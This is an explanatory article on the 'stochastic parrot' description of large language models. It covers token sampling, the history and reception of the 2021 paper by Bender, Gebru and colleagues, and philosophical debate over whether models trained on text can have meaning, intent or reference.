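# The "stochastic parrot" description of language models and the problem of long-horizon coherence

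## How language models write, and where the phrase comes from

"Stochastic parrot" is a description of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a conference paper on the risks of building ever larger models. According to the description, a language model joins pieces of language together by probability, without reference to meaning. People have argued about it ever since. Products built on language models now keep up conversations over hundreds of turns and carry out tasks that run for hours, both of which require staying consistent with what came before. Whether the description can account for that consistency, called long-horizon coherence, depends partly on how these systems produce text.

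### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "parrot" may be a single token, while "parroting" may split into "parrot" and "ing". Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A single run produces only these probabilities, so to generate a sentence, a program picks one token according to them, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

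In *Stochastic Parrots*, an article for the magazine *Science for the People*, Sánchez García and Gasser give an example in which the English Bible is the only training text. The program starts with "In the", which can be followed by seventy-five different words, the most common being "day". Always choosing the most common word would produce the same text every time, so the program chooses at random, as if rolling a seventy-five-sided die weighted towards the likelier words. If the die lands on "beginning", the text becomes "In the beginning", and the program finds which words can follow that and rolls again, repeating the process until there is enough text. This is called sampling, and it explains the word "stochastic" in the phrase, which means random but in line with a set of probabilities.

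Many services let developers set how strongly the random draw favours likely tokens. At one extreme, the model always selects the most likely token, which removes the randomness. The "stochastic parrot" description raises the same questions with or without randomness, because the important issue is where the probabilities come from.

### From counting to transformers

In the Bible example, the probability of "beginning" after "In the" is the number of times "In the beginning" occurs divided by the number of times "In the" occurs. A model that works this way is called an n-gram model, where *n* is the length of the word sequences it counts. Bender and colleagues trace the idea of a language model to Claude Shannon in 1949, and some of the first working versions to the early 1980s, when engineers used them in speech recognition and machine translation systems.

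A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five words, and all the text in the world contains only a tiny fraction of them. An n-gram model's count for most long contexts is therefore zero, and the model has to fall back on shorter ones. This is why n-gram models took only a few words into account, usually five or fewer according to Bender and colleagues, or around eight for the most complex according to Sánchez García and Gasser. If a story names its heroine in the first sentence, the model can no longer use the name by the second.

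Neural networks replace the table of counts with a calculation. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, puts these through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A last step converts the scores into probabilities. The calculation also depends on the model's parameters, which are values adjusted during training. Because the network calculates probabilities rather than looking up counts like an n-gram model, it can give usable probabilities for a context that never occurred in its training text.

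The dominant design today is the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. When a transformer generates text, it computes at each position how much weight to give each earlier token, and combines information from those tokens using these weights. This lets it connect a pronoun directly to a name hundreds of tokens back. Transformers also kept improving as they grew, whereas Bender and colleagues note that extra parameters brought no noticeable gain to LSTMs, an older type of network. Developers then raced to build larger models. The survey of models in Bender and colleagues' paper lists Google's BERT at 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text, OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes, and Google's Switch-C, from early 2021, at about 1.6 trillion parameters. The paper's subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", refers to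 this race.

A model of any size has a context window, the stretch of text it can take into account when it produces the next token. Sánchez García and Gasser put the upper end for neural models of the time at just over two thousand words, or several pages, compared with a clause for n-gram models. Windows have since grown to hundreds of thousands of tokens, enough for a long novel, but text outside the window still has no effect on the next token. A detail that a user mentioned on the first day of a project can therefore affect the output only if it is still in the window or something puts it back there.

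### Training, and the software around the model

The first stage of training is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and run the model on passages from it. They compare the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually comes next, then adjust the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. They repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. If a user types in a question, it may write an answer or five more questions, because the web also contains many lists of questions.

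Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, on human judgments about which of two answers is better, and (especially for mathematics and code) on results that a program can check. Much of this training scores whole answers, whereas pretraining scores one token at a time. The model still outputs probabilities for the next token, and a program still samples one and appends it to the text. Post-training changes only the model's parameters, and therefore which continuations are probable. The 2021 paper discusses pretrained models and "fine-tuning", which then mostly meant brief extra training for one particular task. Training general assistants on human preferences became common only later.

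A model is also different from a product. ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI has changed the models inside it many times. A model on its own keeps no record of earlier exchanges. The product seems to remember a conversation because its software sends the transcript to the model again at every turn. When a user sends a tenth message, the software combines the company's standing instructions, the nine earlier messages with their replies, and the new message into one long text. It then runs the loop on that text until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

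Products for longer work need additional software, which engineers call a harness. The harness can run a web search or a program when the model's output requests one, write the result back into the context, keep notes in files, and call the model again, perhaps thousands of times. If such a system sticks to a plan for six hours, the reason may be the model, the harness or both, but the claim that a language model is a stochastic parrot is only about the model.

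Bender and colleagues touched on this in a footnote about larger systems that steer a model's output towards certain styles or topics. They wrote that such steering is not the same as communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to convey by an utterance. They suggested telling the two apart by asking whether the system, or the organization that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of the output. By that test, adding more software around a model is not enough unless someone is also accountable for what it produces.

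### The paper and the dispute at Google

Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of slides for a talk in Sweden, describes how the paper came about. It grew out of Twitter direct messages between Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI. Seven people, five of whom worked at Google, put the draft together in September and early October 2020, in time for a conference deadline on October 7. The draft cleared Google's internal approval process, and the authors sent it to more than thirty people for comment. Bender describes it as a survey and position paper, with no new data analysis or experiments. People now cite the paper for or against claims about what models can do, but its sentence about the parrot was an argument from existing work that nobody had tested.

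In late November Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or take its employees' names off it. She resisted and asked what the company objected to. On December 2 Google ended her employment. Bender calls this a firing, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In February 2021 the company fired her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell. The paper appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, under the names Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell.

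Bender and colleagues discuss environmental risks first, well before they introduce the parrot. They cite an estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues that training one transformer released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. That training included an automated search through many possible network designs, which produces far more emissions than an ordinary run. This qualification was soon lost, and Sánchez García and Gasser give 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a large neural language model. The 2021 paper compares a single training run of BERT's smaller version to one flight across America. Its larger point is that people in the Maldives or Sudan bear the effects of a warming climate, while nobody was building large models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

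OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2 by following links that users had posted on Reddit. A 2016 survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The makers of another dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex, and Bender and colleagues expected this to remove a good deal of writing by and for LGBTQ people as well. Models trained on such datasets learn their biases. BERT, for example, associated phrases about people with disabilities with more negative words. Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for datasets that have grown too large to document after the fact, and they recommended collecting only as much text as a project can afford to document.

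Their third worry was wasted research effort. Models were beating one test of language understanding after another, sometimes by exploiting accidental cues in the test items, and the authors doubted that pursuing higher scores brought the field closer to machines that understand. They drew on an earlier paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone.

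"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" defines the term in the sixth of its eight sections. It then returns to harms, such as stereotypes spread through machine-written text, cheap material for extremist recruiters, and readers who mistake fluent output for the words of someone responsible for it. One of its examples is a real case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after automatic translation turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew.

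### Before ChatGPT and after it

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than two years after Bender and her coauthors submitted their draft of "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". In *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview from October 2024, Bender recalled that in late 2020 people mostly used language models as components of larger systems and seldom to generate text. Her example is automatic transcription, in which one part of the system proposes several word sequences that could match the sound, and the language model ranks them by how closely they resemble its training text. The content comes from the speaker. OpenAI had begun to offer GPT-2 and GPT-3 as text generators, but this was still a minority use, and Bender said she and her coauthors felt they were "kind of on thin ice" with the part of the paper that motivates the phrase.

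The 2021 text supports her. Near the end, Bender and colleagues ask how to limit the harms of language models "used as stochastic parrots" while keeping the same models for speech recognition. That wording applies the phrase to one use of a model, generating text, although the defining sentence is about what a language model is. They never settled which they meant, and in 2020 they had little reason to.

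*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* correctly predicted that people would take synthetic text for the words of someone accountable. By September 2023 this was common enough that Bender (2023) devoted a talk, *ChatGP-why*, to when, if ever, such text is "safe, appropriate, and desirable". The paper's description of the machines is less certain to fit newer systems, because it predates post-trained assistants with book-length context windows and harnesses around them. Its argument may still apply to these assistants, but somebody has to show that it does.

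Bender has reported two similar phrases that preceded "stochastic parrot", namely "statistical parrot" from the philosopher Regina Rini and "randomized parrots" from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rini, Askell, Chalmers and other philosophers discussed GPT-3 in July 2020 in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, so people were probably making such comparisons that summer.

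The phrase spread beyond academia in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared, when OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". In the interview article by Bender and colleagues, Bender says she took the tweet as an attempt to diminish what it is to be human so that the machines would look more impressive. The tweet also reads as a joke that raises a serious question about how much of human talk is prediction too. Robert Farrow, one of her interviewers, had heard a philosophy professor make much the same joke about his own thinking.

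The American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year for 2023, ahead of "ChatGPT" and "LLM". By 2025 the paper had more than 8,000 citations. Bender told her interviewers that people invested in AI had taken the phrase as an insult to the systems, and that some had then used it to insult other people, which she finds dehumanizing. She said it is just a description when applied to a language model. The interviewers introduce the phrase as shorthand for a range of problems with language models, and mention harmful environmental and labour practices. Those complaints were in the 2021 paper or closely related to it, but they are separate from the question of whether a model's output refers to anything, and a person can accept either criticism without the other.

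The phrase is still in use. Bender's list of press coverage, *Media*, has an entry for June 30, 2026, for an interview in *IEEE Spectrum* headlined "Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on 'Stochastic Parrots'". Because she compiles the list herself, it is poor evidence of how widely people use the phrase, but it does show that journalists were still asking her what she had meant by it five years later.

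## What the phrase claims

The 2021 paper defines a stochastic parrot in less than a page. Bender and colleagues first describe how people talk to one another. Speakers rely on common ground, which is what they believe they share and are both aware of sharing. They want to convey something, and they keep track of what the other person is thinking. Readers do much the same with an author they have never met, forming a rough idea of who wrote the text and what that person expects them to know. Bender and colleagues then say what a language model's text lacks by comparison and why, and a few lines later they introduce the term "stochastic parrot".

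The phrase "stochastic parrot" makes claims about mechanism (how the program arrives at its output), meaning (whether the output is about anything), and social standing (whether anybody can answer for the words). Researchers can test a claim about mechanism by examining a model, but they can't test standing that way, because whether a speaker is answerable depends on other people.

### Intent, the world and the reader

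Bender and colleagues deny that generated text is "grounded in" communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Their example of fluent, on-topic output is a GPT-3 passage about Dmitry Utkin as leader of the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The passage gives his year of birth and describes him as a member of the Russian parliament from 2016 and a commander of battalions in Chechnya and Abkhazia. Most readers would assume that the writer had looked Utkin up and wanted to pass on the results.

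Denying communicative intent means saying that nobody wanted to convey anything. If an intention is an internal state that selects words for their effect on a listener, this is a claim about how the model works, and finding such a state in the model would count against it. But if an intention also requires someone who can be held to what they said, the claim is partly about whether the model can be held accountable, and nothing found inside the model could refute it. The accountability test in the paper's footnote suggests the second reading.

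The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio has gone through the passage sentence by sentence. In *🎯🦜* (2026), he accepts its denial of intent and asks whose intent is at work instead. He answers that it is the company's, since the company built the model to produce text for users, and to some extent the user's, since the model's text is a disturbed version of the prompt. He compares the model to a pinball machine that the prompt sets in motion. On this account, the company and the user both have intentions, but neither intends to tell the reader about Utkin.

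The denial of a world model is mostly a claim about mechanism. A world model is an internal representation of the situation a text describes that the system uses to produce its output. Suppose a character in a story, Anna, puts her keys in a drawer and then moves the drawer's contents to a box. A system with a world model would represent the keys as in the box and write the next scene accordingly. To refute the denial, researchers would have to find such a representation in the network's activity and show that changing it changes the text. Finding it would not be enough, because the claim is that the text is not grounded in a world model, and a network could hold information that never affects its output.

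Salvaggio also notices that the claim is about the text. He accepts that the model has a picture of "its own" world, made from the ways people talk, but denies that this is a picture of the world we live in. His test case is a chatbot connected to live train data. It can correctly report that a train has left, but it receives the train's status as more text, so he thinks little has changed at the level of meaning. This argument isn't convincing as it stands. A station announcer who reads a delay off a screen also receives the train's status as text, and nobody doubts that the announcement is about the train. Any difference must come from what the announcer already knows about trains, and whether text alone could supply that knowledge is a separate question.

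Salvaggio finds the denial about the reader's state of mind the hardest of the three to accept. Companies tune their models on human judgments of which answer is better, so the industry adjusts the text to an imagined reader. But this tuning could produce text that suits readers in general without the model representing any particular reader. There would be stronger evidence of such a representation if a model detected from a user's question that the user had misunderstood a term, and its explanation changed when researchers altered that internal estimate. Whether a model represents its reader is another question about mechanism, and the answer could differ between models.

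### The reason given

The authors say that the text can't have been grounded in any of these things, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and because the machine cannot share thoughts. Salvaggio considers the objection that web text is full of people sharing thoughts with listeners, and answers that the data contain the traces of such exchanges but not the intent behind them.

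His answer supports the denial of communicative intent more than it supports the other two denials. A system with no practice in conversation can still have a world model. A navigation program, for example, has a map of the roads, which is a simple model of part of the world, although it has never shared a thought with anyone. The denial of a world model needs the further premise that languages pair form with meaning and the training data contain only form. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" takes this premise from Bender and Koller's work a page earlier. If that argument fails, the denial of a world model loses most of its support, but the denial of intent could still stand.

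The reason also depends on what counts as training. Bender and colleagues define language models as systems "trained on string prediction tasks", which covers pretraining but not the post-training that today's assistants also go through. Post-training draws on people's judgments of whole answers, so the process now includes a listener of sorts. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), Bender mentions that companies have hired people to write dialogues and possible answers. She cites this as one more reason the machines sound human, and still holds that the mind that readers imagine behind the text does not exist.

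Post-training makes the word "never" hard to defend for current assistants. It doesn't refute the conclusion, because a system can learn to please listeners without having any thoughts to share. But "can't have been" is a claim about what is possible, and it rests on a description of the training data that no longer fits. Somebody would have to examine an assistant trained in 2026 to find out whether its text depends on a model of the world or of the reader.

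### Stitching forms together

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed in its training data. According to the paper, the model joins these sequences using probabilistic information about how they combine, without reference to meaning.

"Haphazardly" is the least accurate word in the definition of a stochastic parrot. *In defense of stochastic parrots*, a Substack essay that supports the phrase, explains "stochastic" by comparing it to dealing a poker hand, and sampling is no more haphazard than that. A defender could say that "haphazardly" means "without a plan", but that would be a claim about mechanism, and evidence that a model prepares words well before it writes them would count against it.

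The accuracy of the claim that a model stitches together sequences from its training data depends on how long the sequences are. Every token a model writes is in its vocabulary, so the claim is true for sequences of one token, but it is just as true of a person who uses only words found in a dictionary. For whole sentences, it is a serious claim about copying that researchers can check by searching the training text. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" doesn't specify a length. Stitching also differs from repeating, because old sequences can be combined into a new text.

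Popular accounts often lose this difference, partly because the word "parrot" suggests both repetition and lack of understanding, though a system could have either one without the other. According to a short history of the word reprinted in Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab*, English speakers have used "parrot" for the bird since the 16th century, and soon began using it for a person who repeats words without understanding them. The reporter's introduction to El País's *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) explains the metaphor as models repeating their training data in a probabilistic way. In the same interview, Bender's own answer is about understanding. She says language models only manipulate form and imitate how people use language in many different contexts.

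The phrase "probabilistic information" applies to every language model, but it doesn't specify how the model arrives at the probabilities. Given "17 + 25 =", a good model assigns a high probability to "42". It might do so because that sum occurs in its training text, or because the network has learned a procedure for adding. The phrase covers both cases, but most people would call only the first one parroting.

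"Without any reference to meaning" could mean that the program contains no step that looks up what a word means. Engineers wrote no such step, but they also wrote no step for grammar, and models learned to produce grammatical sentences anyway. Bender and colleagues call it an interesting question what BERT and GPT-3 learn about linguistic structure from predicting text. If a model can learn structure that nobody programmed, the lack of a programmed step for meaning doesn't settle whether it has learned something that serves the same function. The other reading is that the words in the output don't refer to anything. That is a claim about meaning, and it depends on a theory of reference as well as on facts about the model.

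### How Bender and Mitchell read it now

Bender has consistently presented the phrase as a description. In *Artificial voices sound like us*, from the radio station WHYY, she calls it "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand. According to a summary in the news digest AInauten, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she told Gwendolyn Rak in a June 2026 interview for *IEEE Spectrum* that she had never meant it as a label for all AI, only for language models that generate synthetic text. The digest also reports her as saying that it was a metaphor and not an insult.

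A description can be wrong, as "a whale is a large fish" is. A metaphor doesn't have to be literally accurate, but the 2021 sentence is only partly metaphorical. The metaphor comes after a colon, and the text before the colon is a literal account of what a language model does, each part of which is either accurate or not.

The authors also treated the question as partly empirical at the time. They wrote that no actual language understanding takes place when language models do well on tests of it, and that careful changes to the test items can show this. When researchers removed accidental cues from the items, they found that the models' success had depended on those cues. This is good evidence about those models. But if the authors count a drop in scores on altered tests as support for the description, they must also count a model that keeps its scores as at least weak evidence against it.

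Bender now seems to give performance less weight. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) write that even flawless execution of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This is partly right, since a program that stored the answer to every question on an exam would get full marks without understanding the subject. But the objection to that program is about how it gets its answers, and evidence about a language model's mechanism could still support or undermine the parrot description. If neither performance nor mechanism could count against the description, calling a model a parrot would only show how the speaker intends to use the word "understand".

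In the same article, Bender and Inie warn that metaphors are "seductive, because they create an impression of understanding". They are writing about "hallucinating" and "reasoning capabilities", but the warning also applies to "stochastic parrot". A reader who is told that a chatbot is a parrot may feel that they already understand how it works.

In the title of a 2026 blog post, Margaret Mitchell, Bender's coauthor, denies that AI is a stochastic parrot. She applies the phrase to language models, but not to AI systems that combine them with other parts. By her account, chance enters both in training, which uses randomly chosen batches of text (stochastic gradient descent), and in sampling. She says that language models are not designed for verbatim playback, but draw on representations learned in training and parrot smaller spans according to how probable each is as a continuation. This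 is a milder claim than the 2021 sentence, because a model that draws on learned representations need not be joining up sequences it has seen. The question then becomes what those representations contain.

Bender's distinction has a precedent in *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022), which says that the better models mimic human language, the more people see the systems built around them as human-like. Bender has another reason not to speak of AI in general. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that people apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. None of these programs is a stochastic parrot in her sense, so critics who cite a success in protein folding against the phrase are not addressing her claim.

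Restricting the phrase to models makes it more precise but harder to test from the outside. If a coding assistant remembers a decision from the day before, a defender of the phrase can attribute this to its saved files. That may be right, but the defender has to show it, because the model still produces every word the assistant writes.

Mitchell also says that she and her coauthors wanted a name that would interrupt a common inference. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent machine must be intelligent. Fluency alone is poor evidence of intelligence, but a fluent machine could still be intelligent, and the defining sentence claims more than the warning requires.

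### The claims made in its name

Objections to the phrase appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote that the analogy helps "but only partially". He mainly objected that language models restructure their training material and synthesize new texts, whereas a parrot would give simple repetitions or juxtapositions. Later that year, the journal that published Floridi's paper also published Arkoudas's *ChatGPT is no Stochastic Parrot* (2023), whose title continues "But it also Claims that 1 is Greater than 1". Both halves of the title can be true, because a system can get elementary arithmetic wrong without being a parrot. Correct arithmetic wouldn't rule out a parrot either, since one with a large enough stock of phrases could give the right answers.

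The two sides in such exchanges often have different claims in mind. The table lists eight separate claims people make when they call language models stochastic parrots, several of which are not in the 2021 paper.

| Claim | Is it in the 2021 paper? | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model only has statistics of short word sequences, like an n-gram model | No. The authors describe transformers as a later and more capable kind of model | The design itself: a neural network calculates probabilities for contexts that never occurred in its training text |
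| The model does not reason, even when its answers are right | Partly. The authors deny understanding and say little about reasoning | The internal steps behind an answer, once somebody has said which steps would count as reasoning |
| Its abilities are shallow patterns that break down on unfamiliar problems | Partly, where the authors discuss accidental cues in tests | Results on new problems and on altered versions of old ones |
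| The model cannot learn or change its mind after training | No | Models pick up tasks from examples in the prompt while their parameters stay fixed; whether that is learning is partly a matter of definition |
| Its words have no connection to the things they name | Yes, through the argument that training data are only form | Arguments about form and meaning; comparisons with models that also learn from images or from acting in an environment |
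| Nobody is answerable for what it writes | Yes | Laws, contracts and what companies do when a model's output causes harm |
| The model has no goals of its own | Only for the goal of communicating something | Whether its behaviour keeps to an aim when circumstances change, and whether such an aim is the model's or its user's |
| The model has no conscious experience | No | No test of performance settles it |

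Critics who treat the first claim as the paper's whole argument make it easier to attack. Bender and colleagues knew that n-gram models and transformers differ, and explained how in their history of the field. They say the two are alike in a narrower sense, as systems trained to predict sequences of text. The critics' reading is partly understandable, because "stitching together sequences" that a system has observed is a good description of an n-gram model but a doubtful one of a transformer. Bender and colleagues also repeat a warning from the computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones about the assumptions behind using language models, and remark that it remains apt although she mainly had n-gram models in mind.

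In 2020, OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Bender and colleagues mention this ability, called few-shot learning, but they describe it as retraining a model on very small datasets and base no argument on it. People who now say that a parrot cannot learn from a conversation are making a further claim, which they need to defend separately.

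The claim about shallow patterns is the easiest to test, and the evidence on it has changed the most. Early models often failed when a problem was slightly unusual. Later ones have done well in mathematics competitions and in some research mathematics, where the problems are new, so it is now hard to maintain that models generally break down on unfamiliar material. Critics can still point to particular failures. None of this affects the claim about accountability, because even if a model wrote a flawless proof, it would still be unclear who is responsible when the next one is wrong.

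People can easily switch from one claim about language models to another without noticing. Someone says that language models can't handle new problems, learns that a model has solved one, and replies that the model doesn't really mean anything by its solution. The reply may be correct, but it doesn't defend the first claim. Enthusiasts make the opposite error when they take a solved problem as proof that the model understands, intends and deserves to be believed.

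Some versions of the claim rule out counterevidence from the start. The paper's account of conversation, in which people share common ground and model one another's minds, can be read as a description of how language has worked among humans or as a rule that nothing else counts as using language. The description gives reason to expect that a system without these capacities will have trouble in conversation, and observers can check whether it does. Under the rule, no machine could count as using language, however it behaves and whatever researchers find inside it. People may have good moral or political reasons to adopt such a rule, but they can't then present its result as a discovery about language models.

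Salvaggio's definition is narrower than the one in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots": "systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and operate without accountability". It leaves out the claims that a model stitches text together and lacks a world model. Someone who holds this definition could accept that a model keeps track of where Anna's keys are and still call it a stochastic parrot as long as nobody is accountable for what it writes.

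## Whether text alone can carry meaning

The claim that a language model's words have no connection to the things they name comes from an argument that Emily Bender made with the linguist Alexander Koller, eight months before the parrot paper appeared. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, set it out in full (NLU is natural language understanding). The dispute was already two years old. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, traces it to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018. The argument goes as follows:

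1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information for a learner to work out the relation.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use e to evoke. Understanding an expression means getting from e to the right i. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning s, which stays the same wherever people use it. In "The photographer asked me to do a Napoleon for the camera", the standing meaning of "Napoleon" is only the emperor, and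 the listener has to work out that the speaker means a hand tucked inside a coat. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on form can learn neither M nor C.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Data can carry information about things they don't contain, as tree rings do about rainfall. Bender and Koller therefore have to show that the training text gives too few clues to people's intentions, not just that it doesn't contain them. They do this mainly with thought experiments.

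### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs there, and A and B use them to chat over an undersea cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will respond to whatever A writes. It notices that certain words appear in similar contexts and may treat them as roughly interchangeable. But it has never seen the things A and B write about, so it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

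One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It does well as long as A chats about her day, because such talk is mostly social and the replies only have to be internally coherent. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one and asks for B's experiences with it. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it has noticed that B often answered similar messages about mangos and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may accept the reply, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

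Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, but O has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller say O would fail the Turing test at this point if the bear hadn't eaten A before she could realize she wasn't talking to a person.

In Bender and Koller's story, O passes for B in conversation until a new situation calls for more than past patterns. They expect O's use of language to "eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words are about.

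However, O has no link between words and objects, and it also has very little information, because it has only encountered two people's small talk. A language model's training text includes survival guides and instructions for building catapults. A needs O only to send her the right words, and an octopus that had intercepted a survival guide might manage that without ever seeing a stick.

Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference. People keep having new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. Their argument assumes that memorizing is the only alternative to understanding, but a system could also learn a general procedure, as it might for addition.

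### Bears, sticks and sums

In December 2019, Bender and Koller tried GPT-2 in the octopus's place, using an online demo of a version with 774 million parameters. In their prompt, Robinson cries out that a bear is chasing him and he has only some sticks. The prompt ends with a survivalist saying "Here's what you can do." They printed the first five continuations without selecting among them. The advice in one was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. In another, it was to place the sticks over your head, after which "your heart will stop and you will not feel fear." A third had only the hashtag #YouCanDoIt before it turned into a news report about a grizzly.

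Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals". Its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and one continuation left the sum unfinished and told a story about someone called Blake. They concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and said they "would argue" that it was beyond "any pure LM".

This prediction had already failed when Bender and Koller presented the paper. A few weeks before the conference, OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had full accuracy on two-digit addition when the prompt included some solved examples. GPT-3 was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, trained only to predict text. They had chosen the sum because they thought answering it requires interpreting language in terms of an external world, in this case arithmetic. By that standard, GPT-3's success was evidence of some interpretation.

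Today's assistants get the sum right and respond to the bear prompt with ordinary safety advice. These results are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's argument because the assistants have been through post-training. Bender and Koller say their argument doesn't apply to systems trained on data that go beyond form, such as reading comprehension exercises with marked answers. This exemption also means the argument no longer covers most of the systems people use.

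### Whether meaning has to reach outside language

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language technology researchers in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. Some of this disagreement is about what meaning is.

Piantadosi and Hill object in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) that the octopus test assumes reference determines meaning. People understand "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion" without an object to point to. Even "postage stamp" doesn't get its meaning from the stamps we have seen. A country could make stamps of clear glass or stamps bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. We would recognize all of these as stamps because we know that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have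 it delivered.

According to conceptual role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Similarly, the equation *f = ma* relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them. Most people can't say what mass ultimately is, but they can still think about the equation. A model would therefore have part of the meaning of "stamp" if its internal states for stamps, letters, payment and delivery were related in the right way. Researchers would have to examine those states to find out, because the training data alone wouldn't show this.

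The invented examples weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than they seem to. Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires something outside language, but it need not be a physical object. They explicitly include bank accounts and purely hypothetical worlds in a speaker's mind, so an aphid-sized accordion also qualifies. They also have a reply to the positive theory. A relation between words and some deeper structure that a system could derive from words leaves out the purpose of language, which is to convey intentions.

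Both sides think the octopus knows something about coconuts and is missing something else, so their remaining disagreement is largely over whether to call what it knows "meaning". Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what one looks like. Bender and Koller accept that language models learn "some reflection of meaning", including which words are similar. How much of a concept's role a model has learned is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't depend on which name is used.

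### Whether the training data are only form

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) question the premise that training data contain only form. Suppose ants crawling in the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants' pattern isn't about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved that result. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantial belief about him, which he got from a one-sentence article, is wrong. The name in his message still refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to the man himself.

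This is the externalist theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. Putnam's example is a speaker who can't tell elms from beeches. If she points at an elm and calls it a beech, she has said something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. If people can refer this easily, Mandelkern and Linzen argue, a model's lack of experience with Peano doesn't prevent it from referring to him. Its training data are strings with histories of use, and those histories connect the strings to the world even if the model has no access to the histories. Reference then depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community. They leave that open, along with whether it needs some minimal intention to use words as others do.

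Mandelkern and Linzen note that they ask whether a model's words *bear* a relation to things, while Bender and Koller deny that a model can *learn* that relation. Both could be right, because a model's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even if the model had learned nothing that would help it find one. Externalism is therefore a good reply to anyone who says that a chatbot's words are about nothing, but it does little to answer Bender and Koller's example of A, who needs help with a bear. Externalism may also be too permissive. If a word's history were enough for reference, the output of an n-gram model would refer too, and reference would no longer distinguish a stochastic parrot from anything else.

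*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) proposes a stricter test for whether a model's internal state is about something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying that information helped the system succeed. Text can meet the information requirement indirectly. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

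Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on post-training for selection. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they explain that when developers train a model to give factually accurate answers, its success depends on how the world is. Internal states that help produce true answers persist because they track the facts. They add, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough, as in models trained on board game moves.

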